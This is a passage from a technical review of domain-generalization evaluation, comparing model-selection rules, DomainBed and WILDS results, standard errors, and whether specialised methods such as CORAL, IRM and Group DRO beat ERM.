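ERM and IRM tie with training-domain validation, but IRM wins by almost 12 points with oracle selection. The whole difference comes from the third row, where the domain with reversed colours is hidden. When either of the other two domains is hidden, the training data include the reversed domain. Colour then predicts the correct label for only about half of the pooled training images, so even ERM learns to use shape.

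Suppose that among the 20 IRM networks for the third row, a strong penalty led one to follow shape and a weak penalty left another following colour. On held-back data from the training domains, the shape network scores 75% and the colour network 85%. Training-domain validation therefore picks the colour network, which scores 10% on the test. Oracle selection compares the test scores, 75% and 10%, and picks the shape network. ERM gains much less from oracle selection because nothing in its training favours shape, so there is no good network to pick. The 65.2% is evidence that IRM can learn something here that ERM can't, but a developer without labels from the test domain would have discarded the network that learned it.

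The original IRM result may also depend on tuning with the test domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites Colored MNIST as a case where researchers did this, and calls the practice unrealistic. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original IRM settings came from a 50-trial random search, which chose a penalty weight of about 91,000.

More generally, validating on a domain favours the shape network only if following colour is less than 75% accurate there, that is, if $p$ is above 25%. Both training domains have $p$ below 25%, so held-out-domain validation fails in the third row too, since a network that learns to follow colour in one training domain does well in the other.

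The same rule does badly in the first two rows for a different reason. With the 10% domain hidden, each trial network trains on either the 20% or the 90% domain and is scored on the other. A network that has learned to use colour scores only 10% or 20% on that other domain, while one that has learned nothing scores 50%. The rule therefore probably chooses settings with which networks barely learn, which would explain final scores just below 50%.

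A validation domain with $p$ = 50% would solve the problem, because the shape network would score 75% there and the colour network 50%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* does something similar in its experiments with artificial correlations, where the correlation's strength in the validation domain is between its strengths in the training and test domains. But to set up such a domain deliberately, the developer has to know which correlation will change.

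### Why DomainBed and WILDS disagree about held-out domains

In DomainBed, choosing models by training-domain validation worked better than choosing them by leaving out each training domain in turn. The leave-one-domain-out method lowered ERM's average over the seven datasets from 67.0% to 63.8%, and lowered the averages of the other eight algorithms by at least two points each.

Most of training-domain validation's advantage for ERM comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the advantage falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. For the other algorithms, it then ranges from 0.2 points for CORAL to 2.5 for class-conditional DANN. Training-domain validation still does better for all nine algorithms, but on the more natural datasets its advantage is usually about a point or less.

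When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models by training-domain validation, no algorithm clearly beat ERM. Oracle selection raised ERM's average by two points, mostly through gains on Colored MNIST and on Terra Incognita, where ERM went from 47.2% to 52.7%. They don't conclude that training-domain validation is the right rule.

WILDS, by contrast, reports that its baseline models did as well or better on the test domains when they were chosen by accuracy on separate validation domains rather than on the training domains. The paper suggests that this is because WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, while DomainBed datasets have a few that can differ greatly from one another. When hundreds of wildlife cameras are split at random, the validation cameras are plausibly representative of the test cameras. A network's accuracy on cartoons after training on photographs and paintings is much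 weaker evidence of its accuracy on sketches.

The WILDS paper also mentions differences in procedure, which probably matter. DomainBed has to take the validation domain out of the training data, so the models trained during selection learn from fewer domains than the final model. In Colored MNIST they learn from only one, so IRM has no second domain to compare it with. WILDS sets its validation domains aside from the start, so the training data are the same whichever validation set the developer uses.

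That makes the comparison in WILDS cleaner, but it ignores the training data lost by holding out validation domains. A developer who relied on training-domain validation could train on those domains too, which for Camelyon17 would mean 40 training slides from four hospitals instead of 30 from three. Finding out which rule is better for someone with four labelled hospitals would require comparing a network trained on all four with one trained on three and selected on the fourth.

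A separate validation domain can also be a poor guide to the test domain. On Camelyon17-WILDS, selecting by accuracy at the fourth hospital led to the weakest penalties tried for both CORAL and IRM. Both methods reduce to ERM when the penalty is zero, so the results at the fourth hospital gave no evidence that stronger penalties helped. But ERM is already much more accurate there than at the fifth hospital. A penalty that helps mainly with unusual staining would have had less room to improve accuracy at the fourth hospital, and it might not have been selected even if it worked at the fifth.

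Later comparisons haven't settled which validation rule is better. *Wild-Tab* (2023), a benchmark for tabular data, found that ERM did marginally better with held-out-domain validation on a weather dataset. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which tests networks on new combinations of familiar attributes, found a small difference in the other direction. Selection on held-back examples of the training combinations gave a test accuracy 9.26 points below oracle selection on average, and selection on a combination left out of training gave one 9.97 points below, so the difference between the two rules matters much less than the gap between either rule and the oracle.

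### Rules that use more than accuracy

Some researchers have tried to include a training method's own assumption in the rule for selecting a model. DANN and CORAL train for both low error and similar features across domains, but the usual selection rules use only error. In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prove that there is a trade-off between these two goals, so no model can minimize both. They propose selecting models by both classification error and the discrepancy between domains.

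This is the kind of rule that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask for, but it has the same weakness as the assumption behind it. In Colored MNIST, about half of the digits are red in every domain. A network that classifies digits by colour would therefore have nearly the same distribution of features in every domain, and a measure that compares only these distributions would not detect its reliance on colour.

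Liu and colleagues study a narrower choice, between checkpoints of the same training run. They trained 540 networks and saved 51 checkpoints of each. They used PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, hiding each domain in turn. They compared five training methods: ERM, CORAL, IRM, Group DRO and VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between the training domains.

Several checkpoints are often almost tied on validation accuracy in the training domains. On average, about four were within half a percentage point of the best. Liu and colleagues checked whether the order of these near-best checkpoints on the validation data predicted their order in the hidden domain. The average rank correlation was −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For test accuracy, picking the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy is therefore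 little better than picking one of the near-best at random. Validation accuracy is still useful for excluding bad checkpoints, which these correlations don't include.

Since accuracy can't separate the near-best checkpoints, Liu and colleagues choose between them by the quality of their probabilities. One measure is *calibration*. A well-calibrated network is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The other is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They keep the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy and rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 within this group. They then take the worse of each checkpoint's two scores and pick the checkpoint where that score is lowest. The method uses only training-domain data. They credit the idea of filtering by accuracy and then choosing by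 calibration to earlier work by Yoav Wald and others.

The accuracy filter is essential. When Liu and colleagues selected for calibration alone on Office-Home, they ended up with the untrained network in about 95% of the runs. That network's confidence and accuracy are both very low, so they match closely.

They developed the rule on PACS and then applied it to the 360 runs on the other two datasets. Compared with choosing the highest validation accuracy, it reduced their main calibration error in the hidden domain from about 5.9 to 5.7 and the negative log-likelihood from 3.31 to 3.28. Both improvements are small but larger than chance would explain. Test accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50, so it is unclear whether the rule affects accuracy. However, 14% of all 540 runs, including those on PACS, lost at least one point of accuracy.

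*Temperature scaling* is a simpler remedy and improves calibration more. It divides all of a network's output scores by one number, fitted on the training domains, without changing the network's answers. In a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues, it lowered the calibration error from 5.58 to 5.00, while their selection rule alone lowered it to 5.48. With temperature scaling, the error was almost the same whichever of the two rules had chosen the checkpoint.

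Liu and colleagues also provide recent evidence on the disagreement between DomainBed and WILDS. For ERM and VREx on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, they left out each training domain in turn to choose when to stop training, with the other hyperparameters fixed. This took 216 extra training runs. In the hidden domain, average accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 52.5% for training-domain validation, a difference well within the noise. However, the average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy, in either direction, was 18.2 points instead of 21.0.

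## When two reported scores can be compared

Comparing a new result with a score from an earlier paper is fair only if both papers measured the same thing in the same way, and a shared dataset name doesn't guarantee that. Koh and colleagues alone report seven different ERM accuracies for Camelyon17-WILDS, each averaged over ten seeds with the same kind of network.

| ERM accuracy | Standard deviation | Test data | Training and tuning |
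| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65.8% | 4.9 | fifth hospital | tuned on the training hospitals |
| 70.3% | 6.4 | fifth hospital | official: tuned on the fourth hospital |
| 71.0% | 6.3 | nine of the fifth hospital's ten slides | official |
| 82.9% | 9.8 | the same nine slides | tenth slide added to the training data |
| 84.9% | 3.1 | fourth hospital | official |
| 93.2% | 5.2 | training hospitals | official |
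| 98.7% | 0.1 | training hospitals | tuned on the training hospitals |

Only the 70.3% is the benchmark's official test score, but someone could correctly cite this same paper for an ERM score of 83%, 85% or 93% "on Camelyon17". The first row differs from the official score only in the selection rule, which changes the average by 4.5 points, more than twice the gap between ERM and Group DRO on this dataset.

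### What has to match

Other papers change the experiment itself while keeping the dataset's name. Before comparing two scores, a reader should check the following:

- The network and its starting weights. The official baseline is a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network, trained from scratch. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) uses the same network pretrained on ImageNet, and *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) uses a pretrained ResNet-18.
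- The training procedure. The Fish method in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) starts from a network that ERM has already partly trained, and works best if that first phase stops before the network has converged. The length of the first phase is an extra setting that plain ERM doesn't have.
- Augmentation, especially colour changes, which the first WILDS leaderboard track forbids.
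- The selection rule and the range of settings searched. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* points out that researchers could use test-domain results to choose the range in advance, and then follow DomainBed's selection procedure to the letter.
- The split, meaning which hospitals supply the training, validation and test data.
- The number of seeds and what changes between runs.
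- The benchmark version and the data it allows. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled patches from all five hospitals, cut from slides that the labelled data doesn't use. A network that trains on unlabelled patches from the fifth hospital is doing domain adaptation, although its test patches are the official ones.

The papers with pretrained networks can still compare methods fairly if they run them all under the same conditions. The comparison becomes unfair when a later paper puts one of their scores in a table next to the official 70.3% and attributes the difference to the training method. Small discrepancies in a paper's description of the dataset also need checking. For example, *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* gives the size of Camelyon17 as 45,000 images, a tenth of the real number. This is probably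 a typing error, but a reader has to check that the experiment didn't use a subset.

A Camelyon17 score from DomainBed would not be comparable with the official one either. Besides using pretraining and colour changes, DomainBed's standard procedure would test on each of the five hospitals in turn, train on the other four instead of on three, and average the results. ERM could therefore score well above 70.3% without a better training method. DomainBed's published results can't serve as a reference, because the full results linked from its project description on Ecosyste.ms date from October 2020, two months before the WILDS paper appeared.

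### Standard deviations and standard errors

WILDS gives a standard deviation in brackets after each score, and DomainBed gives a standard error after a ± sign. The standard deviation $s$ measures how much single runs differ from one another, and more runs don't make it smaller on average. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average over $n$ runs, and it shrinks as $n$ grows:

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

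For example, DomainBed's ±0.5 for ERM on PACS comes from three repetitions, so the standard deviation is about 0.9.

For the difference between two methods with separate runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

With ten runs each, ERM and Group DRO give $\sqrt{(6.4^2+7.3^2)/10}\approx 3.1$. The same calculation follows for all three algorithms that Koh and colleagues compared with ERM at the fifth hospital.

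| Method | Accuracy (standard deviation) | ERM's lead | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | 68.4 (7.3) | 1.9 | 3.1 | −5 to 8 |
| IRM | 64.2 (8.1) | 6.1 | 3.3 | −1 to 13 |
| CORAL | 59.5 (7.7) | 10.8 | 3.2 | 4 to 17 |

The results don't show whether ERM or Group DRO is better at this hospital. Bringing the standard error down to half of the 1.9-point lead would take about a hundred runs of each, instead of ten. CORAL, with the settings chosen here, does do worse than ERM at this hospital, and IRM is a borderline case.

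Someone who mistook the bracketed figures for standard errors would calculate a standard error of 10.0 for ERM's 10.8-point lead over CORAL, and would wrongly dismiss the lead as noise. Frikha and colleagues seem to make the reverse mistake. They copy most of their comparison scores from DomainBed and call the ± figures standard deviations, although DomainBed reports standard errors. With three repetitions, the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error.

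Converting one benchmark's error figures into the kind the other reports doesn't make them equivalent, because DomainBed's figures also include random variation from the hyperparameter search and the data split, which stay fixed between runs in WILDS.

### One test hospital is a sample of one

These standard errors describe what would happen if someone ran the experiment again at the same hospital. A developer usually wants to know about other hospitals. Suppose a benchmark had $H$ randomly chosen test hospitals and $n$ separate runs for each. The variance of the average accuracy would be

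$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{hospital}}^2}{H}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{Hn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{hospital}}$ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between hospitals and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs. More runs reduce only the second term. Take 6.4 for the runs and assume 10 points for the hospitals, which is plausible given that ERM's accuracy differs by 14.6 points between the fourth and fifth. Ten runs at one hospital then give a standard error of 10.2 points, and a thousand runs still give 10.0. Two runs at each of five hospitals, which is also ten runs, give 4.9.

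Comparing two methods is safer if hospitals that are hard for one are equally hard for the other, because the difficulty then cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in Koh and colleagues' results. At the fourth hospital, CORAL and IRM both average 86.2% and Group DRO averages 85.5%, all slightly above ERM's 84.9%, but at the fifth hospital all three are below ERM. Their leads at the fourth are small enough to be chance, and that hospital was also used for tuning. Still, if it had been the test hospital, CORAL would not have looked much worse than ERM.

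DomainBed holds out every domain in turn, which is better, but its standard errors still come from repeating the study on the same few domains. In the published PACS results, as Frikha and colleagues reproduce them, CORAL averages 86.2% and ERM 85.5%. CORAL is 3.6 points better on paintings and 0.3 better on photographs, but 0.8 worse on cartoons and 0.5 worse on sketches. If we treat the four domains as a random sample of styles, CORAL's average lead is about 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.0. This estimate is rough because the four experiments share most of their training data, but it gives no reason to expect CORAL to beat ERM on a fifth style.

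The four accuracies also come from four different networks, possibly with different hyperparameters. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* argues that a model for real use should instead work on many unseen domains with one set of hyperparameters, and recommends testing each trained model on several domains.

### How many domains are enough

The number of training domains is also a sample size. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs for its classifier to have an error of at most $\tau$ on almost all new domains. They assume that at least one available classifier performs acceptably on every domain, with a margin $\alpha$ to spare.

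Their answer depends on how independently a classifier can succeed or fail on different domains. Two hospitals are *shattered* if the available classifiers include one that works at both, one that works at neither, and one that works at each hospital alone. ("Works" means an error below $\tau-\alpha$, and "fails" an error above $\tau$.) Success at one hospital is then no evidence of success at the other. A larger set of domains is shattered if every combination of successes and failures is possible, and the *domain shattering dimension* $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set. With $n$ training domains, the classifier with the lowest worst-domain error fails on at most this share of new domains, with probability $1-\delta$:

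$$\gamma=O\!\left(\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly enlarged family of domains, so in the worst case the number of domains has to grow roughly in proportion to $d/\gamma$, however many examples each domain supplies. The dimension is 1 if all domains are similar in a sense the paper defines.

Such a bound is uninformative for a benchmark with three to five domains. Even with $d=1$, 95% confidence and no logarithmic factor or hidden constant, three hospitals give a bound of $(1+3)/3$, which is more than 1, the largest possible share of hospitals, and five hospitals give 0.8. Deep networks are flexible, so their $d$ is probably much larger unless the domains are very similar.

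Learning from three hospitals may still work, because the lower bound concerns the least favourable distribution of domains, and real hospitals may be much more alike than the domains in that distribution. The theory only rules out a general guarantee, so evidence that a method works has to come from testing it on new domains.

Having few test domains is also a problem. If a model reaches the required accuracy at all $m$ randomly chosen test hospitals, we can be 95% confident only that it fails at less than a fraction $1-0.05^{1/m}$ of hospitals. This bound is 95% for one test hospital, 45% for five, and 6% for 48 test domains, the number of test cameras in iWildCam.

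The Camelyon17 hospitals are not a random sample, however. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the assumption of random sampling and lets an adversary choose both the training and the test domains. No method can then guarantee a low error. For example, if all the training hospitals are identical and the new one is very different, the training data contain no information about the difference. The paper's goal is instead a classifier that does about as well on a new domain as the worst of the classifiers with a low error on every training domain.

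Accuracy on the training hospitals can be a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital. The ten ERM networks tuned on the training hospitals average 98.7% there, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so those scores give almost no reason to prefer one network over another. At the fifth hospital, the same networks average 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

*Rural Readiness* also shows that a learner needs far fewer labelled examples if the comparison includes classifiers that fail on a small share of the training domains. The number of examples needed then no longer grows with the number of domains. But the theorem allows failure on at most a quarter of the domains, so it doesn't apply to three hospitals and saves few labels with four or five. When domains are drawn at random, the number of domains needed must still grow with the shattering dimension.

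### Averages over datasets

Differences between methods in DomainBed's seven-dataset average come mostly from the few datasets where their scores differ a lot. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's July 2020 results with training-domain validation, all nine algorithms score between 97.9% and 98.1% on Rotated MNIST. That dataset makes up a seventh of the average, but it adds at most 0.03 points to the difference between any two of these algorithms. A method that halved the error rate on Rotated MNIST, from 2% to 1%, would raise its average by 0.14 points, the same gain as raising DomainNet accuracy from 41% to 42%.

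DomainNet has the opposite effect and accounts for most of Group DRO's deficit against ERM. Averaged over seven datasets, Group DRO scores 65.5% and ERM 67.0%, a difference of 1.5 points. On DomainNet alone, Group DRO scores 33.7% and ERM 41.2%, and this 7.5-point difference contributes about 1.1 points to the deficit in the average. On the other six datasets, Group DRO is only 0.4 points behind on average. IRM's deficit also shrinks when DomainNet is excluded, from 0.9 points to 0.2.

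One dataset can determine which method ranks first. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models by leaving out each training domain in turn, MMD, which matches feature distributions much as CORAL does, had the highest average, 64.7%, and ERM averaged 63.8%. MMD's lead comes from Colored MNIST, where it scored 42.6% and ERM scored 34.2%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Without Colored MNIST, ERM's average is 0.35 points higher than MMD's.

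Papers also average over different sets of datasets. The same July 2020 ERM results average 67.0% over all seven datasets but 76.9% over VLCS, PACS and Office-Home, the three that Frikha and colleagues use.

### Copied scores and rerun scores

A copied score may differ from what the same code would produce today, even if it comes from the right benchmark version. DomainBed's public code did not draw the hyperparameters used for the published results, so Frikha and colleagues reran CORAL, the best earlier method on the three datasets they used.

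| Dataset | CORAL, published | CORAL, rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VLCS | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| PACS | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| Office-Home | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| Average | 77.9% | 76.9% |

The largest change was on PACS sketches, from 78.8% to 73.9%. On PACS overall, the difference of 1.7 points is about three times its standard error of 0.6, which is more than we would expect from chance if that standard error is accurate. But standard errors based on three repetitions are unreliable, so the different draws may not have caused a systematic change.

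Frikha and colleagues propose COLUMBUS, a method that hides the features a network relies on most so that the network learns others. COLUMBUS averages 78.1%, which is 0.2 points above CORAL's published score and 1.2 above its rerun score. The paper also reports a lead of 1.6 points over ERM, but ERM's 76.5% was copied rather than rerun. If a rerun lowered ERM's score as much as CORAL's, the lead would be 2.6 points, and if it raised ERM's score by a point, the lead would be 0.6.

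Naming the exact code version at least shows where a copied score comes from. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) does this for its DomainBed baselines, which come from the version used for the October 2020 results. It also reports selecting models on those datasets by leaving out each training domain in turn, so readers can tell that its scores aren't comparable with scores from training-domain validation.

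## The finding that specialised methods rarely beat ERM

In July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight specialised methods with ERM, using the same data, networks and tuning budget. None beat ERM's average accuracy over the seven datasets by more than one percentage point under any of the three selection rules. They wrote only that they had found it hard to get a substantial improvement on these datasets, not that no method can beat ERM. A method that clearly and repeatedly beat ERM would therefore not contradict their finding about the methods they tested.

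### The comparison in DomainBed

These are the July 2020 averages with training-domain validation, along with each method's best and worst single-dataset results relative to ERM. MLDG trains a network on simulated shifts between the training domains.

| Method | Average accuracy | Largest gain over ERM, in points | Largest loss against ERM, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 1.1 (Office-Home) | 0.8 (Terra Incognita) |
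| Mixup | 67.1% | 1.7 (Terra Incognita) | 1.6 (DomainNet) |
| ERM | 67.0% | – | – |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 0.7 (Office-Home) | 1.1 (Terra Incognita) |
| MMD | 66.8% | 2.1 (Terra Incognita) | 1.8 (DomainNet) |
| DANN | 66.4% | 1.3 (VLCS) | 2.8 (DomainNet) |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 0.8 (VLCS) | 2.9 (PACS) |
| IRM | 66.0% | 0.7 (VLCS and Terra Incognita) | 5.5 (DomainNet) |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 0.1 (Rotated MNIST) | 7.5 (DomainNet) |

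CORAL leads ERM by 0.2 points. Combining the standard errors for the seven datasets gives a standard error of about 0.2 for this lead, so the true lead on these datasets is probably between −0.2 and 0.6. CORAL is also the best of eight alternatives to ERM, which makes it more likely that some of its lead is due to chance.

Each of the other methods beats ERM on some dataset and loses to it on another. MMD's 2.1-point gain on Terra Incognita has a standard error of about 1.5, so it could easily be chance. Mixup's 1.5-point gain on Office-Home and DANN's 1.3-point gain on VLCS are about three times their standard errors, but the table summarises 56 comparisons, and each standard error comes from only three repetitions. A developer with one dataset might gain a point or two from the right method, but the averages don't help much in choosing it.

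CORAL looks better in the published version of the paper, where it leads ERM by 1.3 points on VLCS, 0.7 on PACS and 2.2 on Office-Home. When Frikha and colleagues reran CORAL, its average over these three datasets was a point lower, but they did not rerun ERM.

Except on Colored MNIST, the random searches seem to have produced few networks that were much better than ERM's, so poor choices by training-domain validation are unlikely to explain why the rivals rarely beat ERM. Even with oracle selection, the largest lead over ERM is only 0.5 points, for MMD, and it comes from Colored MNIST. Averaged over the other six datasets, MMD is slightly behind ERM, and the largest lead is CORAL's 0.3 points.

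### The comparison in WILDS

Koh and colleagues ran ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on the WILDS datasets and tuned the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM on the separate validation domains. The table gives ERM's score on each dataset's official metric and how far each other method scored above or below it.

| Dataset | ERM's score | CORAL against ERM | IRM against ERM | Group DRO against ERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
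| iWildCam | 31.0 | +1.8 | −15.9 | −7.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | −10.8 | −6.1 | −1.9 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | −1.5 | −21.7 | −6.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | −9.3 | −11.6 | −4.8 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | −3.3 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | +9.6 | +10.3 | +14.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

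Two cells in the table are empty because CORAL and IRM are hard to apply to object detection. Outside CivilComments, the table has 25 results for the other methods, and only one, CORAL's on iWildCam, is better than ERM's.

Many of the losses are far too large to be chance. IRM's score is half of ERM's on iWildCam and less than a third of it on RxRx1, where repeated runs of either method have a standard deviation of about a point or less. Both CORAL and IRM become ordinary training when the penalty is zero, so a search that included weak enough penalties should have found settings about as good as ERM. The large losses therefore show that these methods did badly with the settings Koh and colleagues tried, not that every penalty does harm. Even so, a developer gains nothing from a method whose best penalty is close to zero.

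On CivilComments, Group DRO raises accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. CivilComments is the only WILDS dataset with a pure subpopulation shift, which is what Group DRO assumes, so the method can give more weight to the small group where the model does worst. CORAL and IRM also improve accuracy, by about ten points, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which samples the small group more often during training, rather than to the penalties.

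Group DRO's gain on CivilComments may have little to do with its worst-group objective, since giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight had already raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. CivilComments also has no unseen domains, so this gain does not contradict the finding that specialised methods rarely beat ERM on them.

### Thirty methods on tissue images

Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, extended DomainBed and used it to compare 30 algorithms on three tasks:

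- Finding tumour in the Camelyon17-WILDS patches.
- Telling dividing cells from cells that look similar, in 20,552 patches from five kinds of human and canine tumour (the MIDOG22 dataset).
- Telling tumour from normal tissue in 281,142 patches, with four kinds of cancer as the domains. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues built this dataset, HISTOPANTUM, themselves.

They held out each domain in turn and chose models by training-domain validation. For each method and test domain, they tried three random combinations of hyperparameters, far fewer than DomainBed's 20, and ran each combination three times. The table shows some of the results as F1 scores.

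| Method | Camelyon17 | MIDOG22 | HISTOPANTUM | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on tissue images | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| ARM | 94.5 | 73.4 | 88.6 | 85.5 |
| CORAL | 95.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
| ERM | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Group DRO | 94.4 | 74.5 | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| IRM | 94.7 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 82.1 |
| DANN | 91.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 80.9 |

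The two leading methods use ERM's training objective. One starts from a network pretrained on 19 million tissue patches instead of ImageNet photographs, and the other adds stain augmentation. The tissue patches came from the same archive as HISTOPANTUM, so Zamanitajeddin and colleagues consider the first method's score on that task closer to domain adaptation. The first method also did well on the other two tasks.

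Plain ERM ranked 17th of 30, which seems to contradict the DomainBed result. Adaptive risk minimization (ARM), which trains a network to adjust to each batch of unlabelled images, beat ERM by 2.9 points on average. That lead came entirely from HISTOPANTUM, where ARM was 11 points ahead. ERM was ahead by about a point on the other two tasks.

ERM's low score on HISTOPANTUM is suspicious. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues repeated the study on random subsets to see how the methods perform with little data, and ERM's F1 score on 3% of HISTOPANTUM was 87.3, almost ten points higher than on the full dataset. More data of the same kind should not make a well-tuned method so much worse. All runs lasted about 30 passes through the data, so training on the full dataset involved about 30 times as many patches, and the networks may have fitted the training cancers too closely. ARM's score on the full dataset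 was 1.3 points higher than ERM's on the subset, and on the subset ARM scored a point less than ERM.

The Camelyon17 results also show that the ranking of two methods can depend on the experimental setup. ERM's accuracy was 95.6% here and 70.3% in WILDS, while CORAL was 0.4 points better than ERM here and 10.8 points worse in WILDS. The patches were the same, but these networks were pretrained and learned from four hospitals instead of three, and each hospital was held out in turn for testing.

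### Methods for sound, video and other combined inputs

The best evidence against the finding comes from models that combine several kinds of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight methods designed for such models. For each method and dataset, they tried the default hyperparameters and ten random combinations, chose one of these settings by training-domain validation, and averaged the results over three seeds.

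The tasks were of three kinds. In action recognition, a network identifies actions from video, sound and optical flow (a record of how things move between frames). The domains are three kitchens in the EPIC-Kitchens dataset, and humans, animals and cartoon characters in HAC. In fault diagnosis, the network identifies motor faults from vibration and sound under new operating conditions. In sentiment analysis, it classifies a speaker's sentiment as positive or negative from video, sound and text, and each domain is a separate dataset.

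| Task | ERM | MOOSA | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC-Kitchens, all three inputs | 63.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% (SimMMDG) | 74.5% |
| HAC, all three inputs | 67.9% | 70.2% | 71.4% (CMRF) | 91.7% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. This fits the sentiment results but understates the others. For networks trained on several domains, they report ten average accuracies per method, because they also tested each pair of inputs for action recognition. Three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, beat ERM in all ten. MOOSA's lead ranges from 1.0 to 8.3 points and averages 3.5. Eight of the ten averages reuse the same two action datasets, and the results have no error figures, so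 this is weaker evidence than ten independent wins would be. Even so, no method in DomainBed had nearly as consistent a lead over ERM.

The gains may come mostly from combining the inputs better rather than from generalising better to new domains. MOOSA adds two training tasks, in which the network predicts the features of one input from another and puts shuffled pieces back in order. It also balances the influence of the different inputs. ERM has none of these additions, which could improve accuracy in the training domains just as much. Comparing the methods' accuracy on new data from the training domains would help to separate the two explanations.

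The ranking of methods also changes between tasks. MBCD has the highest accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens for two of the four input combinations, but it comes last on motor faults, slightly behind ERM. A developer with a new kind of task therefore can't assume that the method with the best published result will help.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained text classifiers to detect malicious prompts and found that standard domain-generalisation methods, such as adversarial training and reweighting, did not close the performance gap between familiar and new datasets.

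### Recent claims of an improvement

Papers still regularly report gains over ERM on DomainBed's datasets. Whether these gains are exceptions to the finding depends on how the ERM baseline was trained.

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) report that their method, SaCRL, beats ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. All their networks use a frozen ResNet-18, so training changes only a few layers added on top. This makes ERM much weaker than usual.

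| Dataset | ERM, frozen ResNet-18 | SaCRL, frozen ResNet-18 | DomainBed's ERM, fully trained ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 62.2% | 64.3% | 79.1% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 78.7% | 75.8% |
| Office-Home | 56.5% | 59.6% | 60.0% |

The last column comes from the published DomainBed paper. Ordinary training of the whole network beats SaCRL on two of the three datasets, by almost 15 points on PACS. Behnam and Wang trained the whole network in one case, PACS with photographs hidden, where SaCRL reached 95.0% accuracy and ERM reached 95.1%. They point out that photographs leave little room for improvement, so this result doesn't rule out a gain on sketches or cartoons.

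They also chose SaCRL's penalty weight from four values by accuracy on the test domain, whereas ERM has no penalty weight to choose. They acknowledge that this is oracle selection, which means a developer without test labels might not get the same gains, even with a frozen network.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. Their method, MESSI, adds six small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes for a given image. MESSI matches features only between domains that rely on the same expert. Averaged over PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, it reaches 66.2%, compared with 61.9% for ERM with the same pretrained network. Nguyen and colleagues chose models by training-domain validation and used the same augmentation and training schedule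 for both methods.

On PACS, they also measured how much of the gain comes from the experts alone. ERM scores 86.2% without experts and 89.1% with them, and the complete method scores 90.9%. More than half of the 4.7-point gain therefore comes from using a different network, trained in the ordinary way. Matching features doesn't explain the rest on its own, because accuracy was only 89.0% when they kept the matching but removed two terms that control how the router distributes images.

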